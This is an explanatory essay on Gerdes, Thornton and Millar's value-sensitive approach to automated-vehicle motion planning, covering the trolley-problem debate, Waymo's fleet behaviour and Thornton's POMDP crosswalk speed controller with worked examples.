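# Gerdes, Thornton and Millar on designing automated vehicles around human values

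## Why the authors turned from crash dilemmas to everyday driving decisions

Human drivers judge by feel how much room to leave a cyclist or how early to brake for someone standing at the kerb, but engineers of automated vehicles have to make these decisions in advance and express them in numbers. Gerdes, Thornton and Millar (2019) argue in *Designing Automated Vehicles Around Human Values* that these small decisions will together determine how the technology affects society, and that engineers should therefore make them with human values in mind.

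When Gerdes, Thornton and Millar's chapter appeared, discussion of the ethics of automated vehicles was mostly about whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit someone. Gerdes and Thornton had started closer to that question than to the everyday driving decisions they later turned to.

### The authors and their terms

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, built a laboratory that studies how cars move and how people drive them. According to his Stanford profile, he was the first Chief Innovation Officer of the US Department of Transportation from 2016 to 2017 and helped develop federal policy on automated vehicles. He also co-founded a company that enables trucks to travel in close convoy, advised Ford on safety and, according to his biography for the FAV Summit, now works on field safety at Waymo, the robotaxi company. Daimler and Ford supported the research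 behind the 2019 chapter.

Sarah Thornton did her doctorate under Gerdes. For her dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), she designed a steering controller and a speed controller, connected their design choices to ethical theories and human values, and tested both controllers on a real vehicle. Jason Millar trained in engineering physics and worked as an engineer for some years before he took up philosophy. He holds a research chair at the University of Ottawa, where he studies how engineers can bring ethical thinking into their daily work. He had been a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, and Stanford Magazine, in *The Dangers of (Self-)Driving Cars* (2018), counted him among a dozen researchers there working on the hard choices automated vehicles raise.

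Gerdes, Thornton and Millar focus on the motion planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed from moment to moment. Sensors supply an incomplete picture of the road. The planner compares possible movements over the next stretch of time, selects the best one by the measure engineers have given it, and repeats the comparison as new readings arrive.

Gerdes and colleagues take their definition of "value" from Alan Borning and Michael Muller, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life." The wording appeared earlier in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, where Friedman, Kahn and Borning use it to cover friendship, morning tea and clean air. They add that facts alone do not entail values, which depend on the interests and desires of people in a particular culture. An engineer can therefore learn from crash statistics how much safer a slower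 approach to a crosswalk is, but not how much delay the extra safety is worth. The values that come up most often in driving are safety, legality (conformity with traffic law) and mobility (being able to get where one is going without undue delay). Pedestrians and the drivers behind have an interest in mobility, as do the passengers.

Value sensitive design is a methodology for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and others began it in the 1990s, according to the project's site, *About VSD*. It has three phases. In the conceptual phase, designers identify the values involved and the stakeholders, meaning anyone whose goals or values the technology affects. In the technical phase, they examine how existing technology helps or hinders those values, or build something that serves them better. In the empirical phase, they study people through interviews,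 surveys, experiments or observation.

An early project on web browsers shows how the phases inform one another. According to Friedman and colleagues, researchers first analysed informed consent and derived five criteria from it, including disclosure and comprehension. They then checked how well two browsers had met those criteria between 1995 and 1999, found that both still accepted all cookies by default, and redesigned a third. Trials of the redesign showed that people stop reading and click by rote if a browser asks for consent too often, so the researchers added minimal distraction, which their original analysis had missed, to their account of consent. Value sensitive design does not specify how a team should organise this work, and Gerdes and colleagues describe their approach as a wrapper around it, with a set process and tools suited to engineering.

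### From programming ethics to programming ethically

Before the project turned to values, Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, matched two families of ethical theory to two tools from control engineering. They represented consequences as costs, whose total the software minimizes, and duties as constraints, such as a ban on crossing a double yellow line, which the software must obey even when breaking them would lower the total cost. When a vehicle cannot satisfy every constraint at once, the software converts the constraints into very high costs, and the size of each cost determines which rule the vehicle breaks.

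That work already covered everyday driving. Gerdes and Thornton opened it with following distance and the space a vehicle should leave a pedestrian at a corner, alongside unavoidable accidents. They also doubted that software could predict injuries well enough to choose between them, and thought it more reasonable to concentrate on avoiding collisions. But they still saw the task as finding the right ethical principles and writing them into the controller.

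In June 2015, Gerdes and colleagues held a workshop called "Towards Programming Ethics in Automated Vehicles" at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research for philosophers, engineers, lawyers and psychologists. In her opening talk, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher then at Santa Clara University, objected to the title. She argued that the problem was how to program ethically, not how to program ethics into vehicles, and that engineers needed processes and techniques that would encourage them to work ethically. Gerdes and colleagues consider the workshop a success because of that challenge, though nobody left with an answer to the original question.

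Thornton kept using costs and constraints after Vallor's remark, and any motion planner still needs numbers that weigh one aim against another. Under the first approach, an engineer had to justify the fit between an algorithm and an ethical theory. The second approach also requires the engineer to justify how the numbers were chosen, including whose values were discussed and why they were balanced as they were.

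### The case against the trolley problem

The turn to everyday driving put the authors at odds with a large literature on crash dilemmas. In the thought experiment called the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers have replaced the trolley with an automated vehicle and run surveys and experiments to learn whom the public would want the vehicle to spare.

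Gerdes and colleagues object that a motion planner makes a series of choices of speed and path, in surroundings that keep changing and that the sensors show imperfectly, whereas a crash dilemma presents a single choice between known outcomes. Suppose a person is standing beside a crosswalk and may or may not step out. The software can slow the vehicle a little, take new readings and slow it again. If a collision becomes unavoidable, the vehicle's speed over the previous few seconds has already determined much of what matters, and an ethics that begins at the moment of impact leaves out those earlier choices.

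This shows a mismatch with engineering practice, but not that dilemmas never happen or that thinking about them is pointless. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with the engineers at the same Stanford centre, made the fuller case. In an article for The Conversation, he recalled that he had expected to discuss passengers' lives against pedestrians' lives. He was surprised that the laboratory spent its meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought was an easy question.

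Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, defines a trolley case by three conditions: a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the agent can still choose who is harmed, and the outcome of each action is certain. He grants that such cases are useful for comparing moral principles, running psychological experiments and teaching. They also reveal a social dilemma, since most people approve of vehicles that would sacrifice a passenger for the greater good but would not want to ride in one. He has four objections to the cases, but their rarity is not one of them, because even rare situations will occur over enough driving.

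Himmelreich says the conditions for a crash dilemma "might" conflict in practice, depending on engineering facts he cannot settle. A vehicle that cannot avoid a collision because its systems have failed probably cannot select who is harmed either. If the systems work and a pedestrian appears in front of a slow-moving vehicle, there is time to choose, but the harms are unequal, because the pedestrian may die while a passenger whose car hits a wall may only be injured. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, there is probably too little control left for a choice.

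He also objects that trolley cases suit software that follows explicit principles, whereas much current software learns its behaviour from examples. Choosing between these approaches has ethical consequences that trolley cases don't reveal. His political objection is that in a trolley case one person gives a moral verdict, but a society whose members disagree deeply about morality needs a fair way to settle on a common rule. Finally, he questions the verdicts as evidence, because they may not carry over when the details change or when outcomes are only probable, and because people's intuitions are least reliable in situations far from their experience.

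Himmelreich recommends studying mundane situations, such as left turns and crosswalks with poor visibility, instead of trolley cases, partly because automated driving requires specific instructions. A human driver understands "slow down", but an engineer has to specify by how much, given the car close behind and the likelihood of pedestrians in that street at that hour. Copying human drivers would not solve the problem, because they do not treat everyone alike. In The Conversation, he cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer.

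The other reason is scale. A software setting governs every vehicle that runs it, at every crosswalk, so it has a much larger overall effect than one driver's habits. Some of these effects are easy to miss. American courts base damages for a death partly on the income the victim's dependents have lost. Himmelreich points out that a manufacturer that wants to keep its liability equal across neighbourhoods therefore has a reason to make its vehicles drive more carefully in rich ones than in poor ones.

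### Keeling's defence

Geoff Keeling, then a philosopher at the University of Bristol, answered Himmelreich and other critics in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). He sorts their objections into four arguments and rejects each.

Keeling calls the first the Not Going to Happen Argument. He replies that trolley cases can be relevant even if no vehicle ever meets one. No real gas is an ideal gas, yet physicists learn a good deal about real gases from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. Trolley cases similarly isolate the features that make an act right or wrong. Most people think a trolley driver may steer away from five workmen and kill one, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with the organs. The number of deaths is the same, so something besides the amount of harm must matter. Keeling directs this against three researchers who had called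 avoiding harm the "main safety goal" of any driver. He reads them as saying that only harm counts. The phrase does not commit them to that, but testing a principle against paired cases is a sound method even if he has misread them.

Against the Moral Difference Argument, which holds that real collisions involve risk and trolley cases do not, Keeling turns to the standard theory of decisions under risk. On its best-known rule, the vehicle should take the action with the highest total of

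cr(ω) × u(x)

summed over every state ω that the world might be in. Here cr(ω) is the probability the software assigns to that state, and u(x) is the moral worth of the outcome x that the action would produce in it. For a pedestrian at the kerb there might be two states, one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which the pedestrian stays put. Keeling's point is that trolley cases bear on u alone, and that nobody can calculate an expected worth without first settling what has worth.

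Someone can learn from trolley cases that killing is worse than letting die, but designing a speed controller also requires knowing how many seconds of delay are justified to remove a very small chance of killing someone. Keeling accepts that risk raises a further problem of this kind, which engineers face at every crosswalk.

Keeling makes his largest concession in answering the Impossible Deliberation Argument. He accepts Himmelreich's objection as decisive against the collision algorithms that some philosophers have written using trolley cases. Derek Leben, for instance, would have the vehicle compare everyone's chances of survival and choose the action under which the worst-placed person fares best. Such algorithms require knowledge that vehicles lack and explicit rules that engineers seldom use. But a theory of what makes an act right need not also be a procedure for deciding what to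 do. Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, for example, allows a bystander to divert a trolley towards one person, whose death is a side effect of saving five, but forbids pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body. Keeling would have engineers, philosophers and other stakeholders consider principles like this when they practise value sensitive design, and he cites Thornton's dissertation for the process he has in mind.

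The Wrong Question Argument is Himmelreich's point about politics. Keeling agrees that an acceptable answer needs broad support in society, but denies that this is enough, since a majority could favour an immoral rule. Laws against theft and murder also rest on moral arguments, and hardly anyone rejects those laws. He concedes that the problem has "a social choice element", but leaves open how much weight it should have and who should do the choosing.

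The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Neither philosopher now thinks engineers should derive a vehicle's behaviour from a list of dilemmas, and Himmelreich never denied that dilemmas can sharpen moral principles. Keeling has shown that they can correct a careless statement of what matters, which is useful in the conceptual phase of a design. Keeling's four replies do not address Himmelreich's points about specificity and scale, so those points still stand.

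Keeling's later work moved in the same direction. In Keeling, Evans, Thornton and colleagues (2019), *Four Perspectives on What Matters for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, he considers software that rates an object as 50 per cent likely to be a person and 50 per cent likely to be a tree. He thinks the most plausible rule is for the vehicle's aversion to hitting an object to rise continuously with the probability that the object is a person. How steeply it should rise is a design parameter, a number that engineers choose. He thinks philosophers should make such uncertainties precise and discuss with engineers what morality requires under them, and that designing the algorithms is "better left to engineers".

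## How a conflict between values is found and settled

An engineer can set a design parameter, such as how steeply a vehicle's aversion to hitting an object should rise, without noticing that the choice favours some people over others. Gerdes and colleagues therefore begin with a workshop, held before anyone has written an algorithm, for a wide range of stakeholders, from company executives and engineers to transport officials, uniformed services, business owners and residents. The group discusses one driving scenario, and Gerdes and colleagues have found that the workshop's success depends heavily on choosing a good one. The scenario has to be specific enough to picture, accessible to people of different backgrounds, and able to expose the main value tensions, meaning conflicts in which serving one value, or one person's value, undermines another.

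The group names the values and tensions it finds and looks for a way to settle each tension. The engineers then choose a technical design that can express those values, write down which design parameter affects which value, and build the system. Agreements from the meeting may not hold at this step. People can readily agree to balance safety against delay at a crosswalk, but the engineer has to choose a speed of, say, 4 or 6 metres per second. Gerdes and colleagues want engineers to check at this point whether the agreed approaches still seem appropriate. They think an earlier agreement makes it easier to go back to the stakeholders about any that need revising.

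Once the system works, the engineers check it against the original values and tensions, if possible with some of the same stakeholders. They can run simulations or user studies, and estimate the effects on traffic where suitable models exist. Ethicists examine the team's reasons for settling each tension as it did, and lawyers study case law or conduct jury research.

### Routes, platoons and crosswalks

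Routing shows how easily a team can overlook a value. A common routing algorithm, A*, searches a map for the cheapest path. For each junction n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching the junction and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from there to the destination. It then explores the junction with the lowest total. The length and speed limit of each road might determine g, and h might be the remaining distance along a grid of streets. An engineer will naturally measure both in travel time, and then nothing in the formula represents the people who live along the route.

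Navigation apps had already turned quiet streets into commuter routes when Gerdes, Thornton and Millar wrote. Traffic engineers used to balance competing claims on a street through road standards, which rested on decades of research and public comment. Now a change to a weight in a routing algorithm can alter a street's traffic very quickly. Gerdes and colleagues list other values that travel time leaves out, including environmental impact, waiting times in a shared fleet and the safety of people walking or cycling along the route. Adding a value can also do harm. An algorithm that avoids high-crime areas may protect passengers but deprive those neighbourhoods of the service.

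Residents of Westchester complained to ABC7 Los Angeles that robotaxis were parking on their blocks at all hours between trips (*LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026). An algorithm that counted only passengers' travel time would give this parking no weight.

In truck platooning, by contrast, the values are obvious to anyone who has driven near a platoon. Two trucks travel close together to save fuel, and a link between them coordinates their braking. A smaller gap saves more fuel but makes a collision more likely if one truck brakes harder than the other can. Other drivers need room to get around or between the trucks, especially near exits, and the driver of the second truck wants to see the road ahead. These values are hard to satisfy together because they all depend on the following distance, which an engineer can change in seconds.

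Gerdes and colleagues describe a man who stands beside a crosswalk looking down at a device in his hand. The vehicle cannot predict whether he will cross, either from ten metres away or when it is closer. California law requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian within a marked crosswalk, but the vehicle has to choose its speed before it can determine whether he will enter it. An engineer who considers only the man and the law will make the vehicle very cautious. This delays the drivers behind, and some may overtake, which can endanger the same pedestrian.

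### Prioritize, compromise or reframe

Gerdes and colleagues recommend three ways to settle a tension between values. Designers can prioritize, securing one value first and pursuing the others only within the limits it sets. They can compromise by partly satisfying several values, for example by adding a penalty for residential streets to the routing cost. They can also reframe the problem so that the tension disappears.

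The platoon shows how much depends on the choice between them. The following numbers are illustrative. Both trucks travel at 29 m/s, about 104 km/h. In an emergency the lead truck brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s. A truck with speed v, delay τ and braking rate a needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. The lead truck needs 29²/12, or about 70.1 m. The follower needs 2.9 m for the delay and 84.1 m for braking, 87.0 m in all. It therefore has to start at least 16.9 m behind to avoid a collision.

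If the team prioritizes safety, 16.9 m becomes the minimum gap, and no fuel saving can justify a smaller one. Someone still has to judge which emergency to plan for. If the follower might brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because its brakes are worn, the minimum rises to 37.9 m. Gerdes and colleagues say that the other values come in once the team has set "an appropriate level of safety", and most of the argument is likely to be about that level.

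A compromise gives each value a weight instead. Suppose the software minimizes

C(d) = αd + β(16.9 − d)²

for gaps d of up to 16.9 m, where α is the cost of the extra fuel for each metre of gap and β determines the penalty for falling short of the safe distance. The minimum lies at d = 16.9 − α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1 the trucks drive 11.9 m apart, and in the emergency described above the follower hits the lead truck at a relative speed of about 5 m/s. A larger β brings the gap closer to 16.9 m, but with this formula it never quite gets there. A penalty that rose steeply from the first missing centimetre would keep the gap at 16.9 m, so the shape of the formula matters as well as the weights.

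Gerdes, Thornton and Millar suggest using Pareto optimality to analyse compromises. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting would improve one value without worsening another. In this example, if only fuel and collisions count, gaps above 16.9 m are not Pareto optimal, because they use more fuel without preventing any collision in the planned emergency. Pareto optimality does not determine which of the smaller gaps to use, since shortening the gap saves fuel but reduces safety.

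Reframing could be as simple as changing the order of the trucks. If the truck with the weaker brakes leads, the follower closes in by only about 15 cm before it starts to drop back, which removes most of the conflict between saving fuel and safety. The example Gerdes, Thornton and Millar give is the crosswalk, where a different street design or system of traffic control could remove the question of who goes first. They think such solutions are often the most effective, but these can require significant change, and a vehicle manufacturer cannot redesign a city's streets.

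### Where courtesy comes in

Gerdes and colleagues name mobility, safety and legality as the values that drivers balance. They do not name courtesy, meaning consideration for other road users beyond what the law requires. Thornton adds two similar values, "care and respect for others" and "fairness and reciprocity", in her part of *Four Perspectives*. But in her first version of a crosswalk design, she assigns them to the same engineering specification as safety and legality, so the controller does not handle them separately.

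For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, twelve from universities and six from industry, about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into thirteen categories and put courteous driving under "social legitimacy", separate from compliance with traffic law. One expert argued that a vehicle must avoid actions that appear threatening, regardless of its technical margin of safety.

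An incident in San Francisco shows why the separation is useful. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Marc Schreiber says that a robotaxi began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk. Nobody was hurt and he lost no time, but he was "taken off guard". A team that recorded only collisions and delay would have no record of this.

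Suryana and colleagues also showed their experts a case in which legality conflicts with other values. An automated vehicle carrying a passenger who must get to a meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. Gerdes and colleagues cite an earlier planner by Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli that handles a blocked lane with a more exact rule, which allows the vehicle to cross the double line only after stopping behind the obstacle.

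### Small choices across a fleet

The case for this procedure depends on the claim that small decisions add up. Suryana and colleagues make the same point about scale as Himmelreich. Their example is a crosswalk with limited visibility, where slowing down protects pedestrians but reduces traffic flow. They use it to explain why they conducted their interviews and do not measure the effect on traffic. How robotaxis behave in service is a better test of the claim, and most of the available reports are about Waymo.

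The clearest example comes from a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before they proceed. This is a sensible precaution for one vehicle at one junction. But on the Saturday of the failure, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals and the requests piled up. Waymo acknowledges that vehicles waiting for answers added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society identifies a likely difficulty with any approach that treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

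Waymo has also changed how its vehicles balance caution against mobility. In late 2024, Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen of them failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, the company replied that its vehicles look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, and may not stop if the cars alongside do not yield. By June 2025, the vehicles were starting to roll when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as human drivers often do. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes this as technically against the rules.

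Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its vehicles "confidently assertive" because passive ones disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane beside a double yellow line. The law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic, and Waymo's vehicles now go around the truck. His reasoning matches what Gerdes and colleagues say about the drivers behind the automated vehicle. Waymo is settling this tension between values for thousands of streets through software updates.

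Another Waymo manager denies that there was much tension to settle. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco*, he told another publication that the company had expected a trade-off but found that an assertive vehicle is more predictable to the people around it. That may be true for other drivers, but pedestrians may need a different signal. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which a pedestrian hesitated in front of a turning vehicle, nine of them involving automated vehicles. In several of the nine, the pedestrian slowed down although the vehicle had made no sudden movement. The paper suggests that the vehicle's smooth, steady speed gave no sign that it would yield. Nine cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that a vehicle can drive smoothly and still be hard for pedestrians to interpret.

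Other robotaxis have kept the older balance. Passengers in China interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found the vehicles overly cautious. One complained that a robotaxi would drive perhaps another kilometre to make a legal U-turn. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for making an illegal U-turn. That turn may have been an error rather than a different setting of the same parameter, and Waymo would not discuss particular violations with Bindley.

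Errors spread across a fleet just as deliberate choices do. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 cases in one school year of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, some while students were getting on or off. Waymo recalled the software. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's vehicles from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). One had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, and Waymo issued another recall, which it carries out through a software update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A single update can correct a whole fleet or give all of it a new fault, whereas human drivers' bad habits have to be corrected one person at a time.

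The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers in four cities, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police. That figure combines the effects of every setting in the software, so it cannot show whether a particular change at crosswalks helped. It also excludes problems that involve no crash, such as the disruption to emergency crews that Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) describes, citing a CNN investigation. The power failure directly supports the claim about small choices. The evidence on crosswalks is still a handful of observations, and none of these reports measures how a change in yielding affected delay or injuries across a city.

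### Value conflicts in the operating specification

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal way of finding conflicts. It starts from the operational design domain, the specification of the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate safely. The paper proposes a value-aligned operational design domain, which adds an order of priority among values, the contexts in which that order applies, and rules for when the vehicle must hand a decision to someone else.

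Priorities can depend on the situation. In *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account on AIhub, safety might always come before comfort, while punctuality comes before saving energy only when the passenger has an important appointment. This is what Gerdes and colleagues mean by prioritizing, with the conditions stated explicitly.

Gerdes and colleagues find conflicts by having people discuss a scenario that someone has already chosen. Rakow and colleagues instead have developers begin with rough assumptions about stakeholders' values and build a model of the vehicle and the people around it, each with goals, beliefs and possible actions. An agent in the model faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, none of its strategies clearly serves its goals better than the others. The developers find conflict scenarios by simulating the model or analysing which situations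 it can reach. They then show these scenarios to stakeholders, correct their assumptions and the model, and repeat.

In their example, cyclists feel intimidated by vehicles that pass legally but too close. The developers give comfort little weight in the modelled vehicle's behaviour and use the analysis to find passes that cyclists would dislike. When cyclists see these passes under different conditions, they may mention noise or splashing water, which the developers had not considered. The analysis can find situations that nobody in a meeting would have thought of, but only ones involving the people and actions in the model. For example, a model without residents would not have revealed the complaint about parked robotaxis in Westchester.

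Rakow and colleagues present their design as a complement to value sensitive design and as a vision for an architecture. It lets a vehicle refer a conflict it cannot settle to the passenger or to a fleet management system, and these handover rules most need testing at scale. Waymo's vehicles sent similar requests at the unlit signals in San Francisco, and the answers came too slowly. A specification that allows handovers would therefore also have to state how many requests the people in charge can handle at once and what a vehicle should do while it waits.

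## How values become terms in a speed controller

Ranking values by priority does not determine how fast the vehicle should drive. In 2018, Thornton worked out how fast it should drive at a single crosswalk. Her part of *Four Perspectives* describes the steps, from identifying the people affected to writing the controller's equations.

In her scenario, an automated vehicle approaches a marked crosswalk on a two-lane road. A van parked illegally just in front of the crosswalk hides part of it. The vehicle already has a clear path around the van, so the controller only has to choose the speed.

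### From stakeholders to specifications

For her first iteration, Thornton lists five stakeholders: the automated vehicle, its occupants, a pedestrian who may be crossing, the authority of traffic law and the parked van. She leaves cyclists and bystanders for later iterations. Drivers behind the vehicle are not on the list, although the 2019 chapter discusses their delay.

Thinking about these stakeholders leads her to add five values to safety, legality and mobility. She then groups all eight under three engineering specifications.

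| Specification | Values it stands for | What the controller uses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and legality | Safety, legality, care and respect for others, fairness and reciprocity, respect for authority | Speed, distance to the crosswalk, whether a pedestrian is crossing |
| Efficiency | Mobility, individual autonomy | Speed |
| Smoothness | Trust and transparency, along with the occupants' comfort | Change in speed |

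### Planning around a hidden pedestrian

The van blocks the vehicle's view of part of the crosswalk, so Thornton uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of choosing actions in sequence when only part of the situation is visible. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A rule for yielding might be enough if the vehicle could see the whole crosswalk.

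Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, built an early version with a small set of states. Each state combines the vehicle's speed, in steps of 1 m/s up to 10 m/s, its position along a 60-metre path, in steps of half a metre, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. Only the pedestrian is uncertain. The planner therefore keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and revises it after each action a and observation o:

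b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all the states s that the world might have been in. T is the probability of moving from s to the new state s′, and O is the probability of the observation if s′ is the true state.

When a van blocks the view, detecting nobody is only weak evidence that the crosswalk is empty. Suppose, for illustration and ignoring false alarms, that the planner starts with a 20 per cent probability that someone is crossing, and that the sensors would detect a person behind the van only 30 per cent of the time. If they detect nobody, the probability falls only to about 15 per cent. With a clear view and a 95 per cent chance of detection, it would fall to about 1 per cent.

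Solving a POMDP exactly is difficult because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Thornton uses an approximation called QMDP. It first solves the easier problem in which the planner can see everything. The solution is a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, the total reward to expect from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. The planner then picks the action with the highest

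Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

The method in effect assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. The computer does the heavy calculation in advance using dynamic programming, which calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Thornton chose this approach so that engineers could inspect and verify the policy before putting it on a vehicle.

QMDP's drawback is that it ignores the value of what the planner might learn from an action. Thornton considers it suitable here because the vehicle's actions do not gather information. That is debatable, since edging past the van reveals more of the crosswalk, and human drivers edge forward for that reason. A QMDP planner may also edge forward, but the prospect of a better view does not affect its choice.

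### The three terms of the reward function

The reward function scores each situation and action, and so states what the planner is to pursue and avoid. Thornton's is the sum of three terms:

R(safety and legality) = −[ζv²/(d + ε) + η·1(d = 0)]·1(c)

R(efficiency) = λv·1(not c)

R(smoothness) = −ξ(aΔt)²

Here v is the vehicle's speed, d its distance to the crosswalk, a its acceleration and Δt the length of a time step. The statement c means that a pedestrian is crossing, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false. The weights ζ, η, λ and ξ are positive numbers that the engineer chooses, and ε is a small buffer that keeps the penalty finite at the crosswalk.

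The first term penalizes speed close to an occupied crosswalk. A vehicle needs a deceleration of v²/(2d) to stop within a distance d, so apart from the buffer, the penalty is proportional to how hard the vehicle would have to brake. The weight η adds a fixed penalty for being at the crosswalk while someone is crossing, whatever the speed.

The efficiency term rewards speed only when nobody is crossing, and the safety penalty applies only when someone is. The two values compete only because the planner must set a speed while it is uncertain whether a pedestrian is on the crosswalk.

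The smoothness term penalizes the square of the change in speed. Slowing by 4 m/s in a single step adds a penalty of 16ξ, while slowing by 1 m/s in each of four steps adds a total of 4ξ.

A one-step calculation, much simpler than the real planner, shows what the weights do. Suppose the vehicle chooses a speed once, ignoring smoothness and everything that happens later. If p is the probability that someone is crossing, the expected reward, apart from a part that does not depend on speed, is

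−pζv²/(d + ε) + (1 − p)λv

and the speed that maximizes it is

v = (1 − p)λ(d + ε)/(2pζ)

With p = 0.2, λ = 1, ζ = 4 and ε = 1, the best speed is 10.5 m/s at 20 metres from the crosswalk and 3 m/s at 5 metres. If the sensors then detect nobody behind the van and p falls to 0.15, as in the example above, the best speed at 5 metres rises to about 4.3 m/s. With a clear view and p at about 0.01, the formula gives 60 m/s, so the controller would need a separate speed limit.

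Doubling ζ halves all of these speeds, and doubling both ζ and λ leaves them unchanged, so a safety weight of 4 is meaningful only relative to the weight on mobility. Few stakeholders could say whether ζ should be 4 or 8, but many could judge whether 3 m/s or 1.5 m/s is a reasonable speed five metres from a half-hidden crosswalk.

### Simulation and track tests

Thornton's early version had a cruder reward function. It gave 100 points for reaching the end of the path and deducted 50 for failing to yield and 5 for driving faster than 6 m/s when the vehicle could not see a pedestrian crossing. The planner set the vehicle's speed at between 0 and 100 per cent of the desired speed. It used a grid of the road ahead to estimate how much the van was hiding, with laser readings marking each tile as free, occupied or unobservable.

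In simulation, Thornton compared the POMDP planner with a simple baseline, which reduced speed as the number of unobservable tiles rose, and with an "oracle" that always knew where the pedestrian was. When the pedestrian was hidden behind the van, the oracle yielded. The baseline slowed to pass the van, returned to its normal speed and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP planner slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck behind the van.

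Thornton judged the POMDP planner too conservative. The steering software caused part of the problem because it plans over a shorter distance at lower speeds. At 2 m/s, that distance was too short to find a path around the van. No term in the reward function represented this problem, so an engineer could not have found it by reading the weights. When the pedestrian was visible, the baseline stopped correctly, while the POMDP planner barely got around the van and varied its speed before stopping at the crosswalk.

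The later version used the three terms given above and controlled acceleration directly. Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested it in real time on a closed course. *Four Perspectives* gives results from an automated Ford Fusion, again compared with a simple baseline, which drove at its normal speed until it detected a pedestrian and then braked at the constant rate needed to stop at the crosswalk.

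The braking formula shows why it helps to slow down before a pedestrian is visible. A vehicle that detects someone 5 metres ahead while travelling at 10 m/s has to brake at 10 m/s², about as hard as tyres allow on a dry road. At 3 m/s it needs only 0.9 m/s². On the Ford Fusion, the POMDP controller approached the crosswalk cautiously in case a pedestrian appeared from behind the van. Its acceleration was not smooth, even though the reward function had a term for smoothness, and Thornton names this as something to improve.

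Thornton kept the baseline simple to make the effect of each design choice visible. Almost any controller that slowed down when its view was blocked would have looked more cautious than the baseline. The test shows that the planner accounts for the possibility of a hidden pedestrian, but not that the people at the crosswalk would accept its balance between safety and delay.

In her thesis, Thornton takes the speed controller through two iterations of value sensitive design, and both use a POMDP.

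### What hand-written rewards can get wrong

Thornton uses a single term for safety and legality because she reads section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code as suggesting that lawful and safe driving strongly correlate. An engineer who raises ζ to make the vehicle yield more strictly therefore also makes it more cautious, and cannot trade one value against the other. *How Driverless Cars Think*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that a developer can design a vehicle always to drive as safely as possible or always to follow the law, but not always to do both. If everyone else is speeding, for example, the safest speed may be illegal.

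The shared term is a reasonable simplification at this crosswalk because the centre line is dashed. It would fail on a road with a double yellow line, where going around the van would be illegal. Thornton tested her own steering controller on such a road. It has separate objectives for avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law, and she used virtue ethics to help justify their relative weights.

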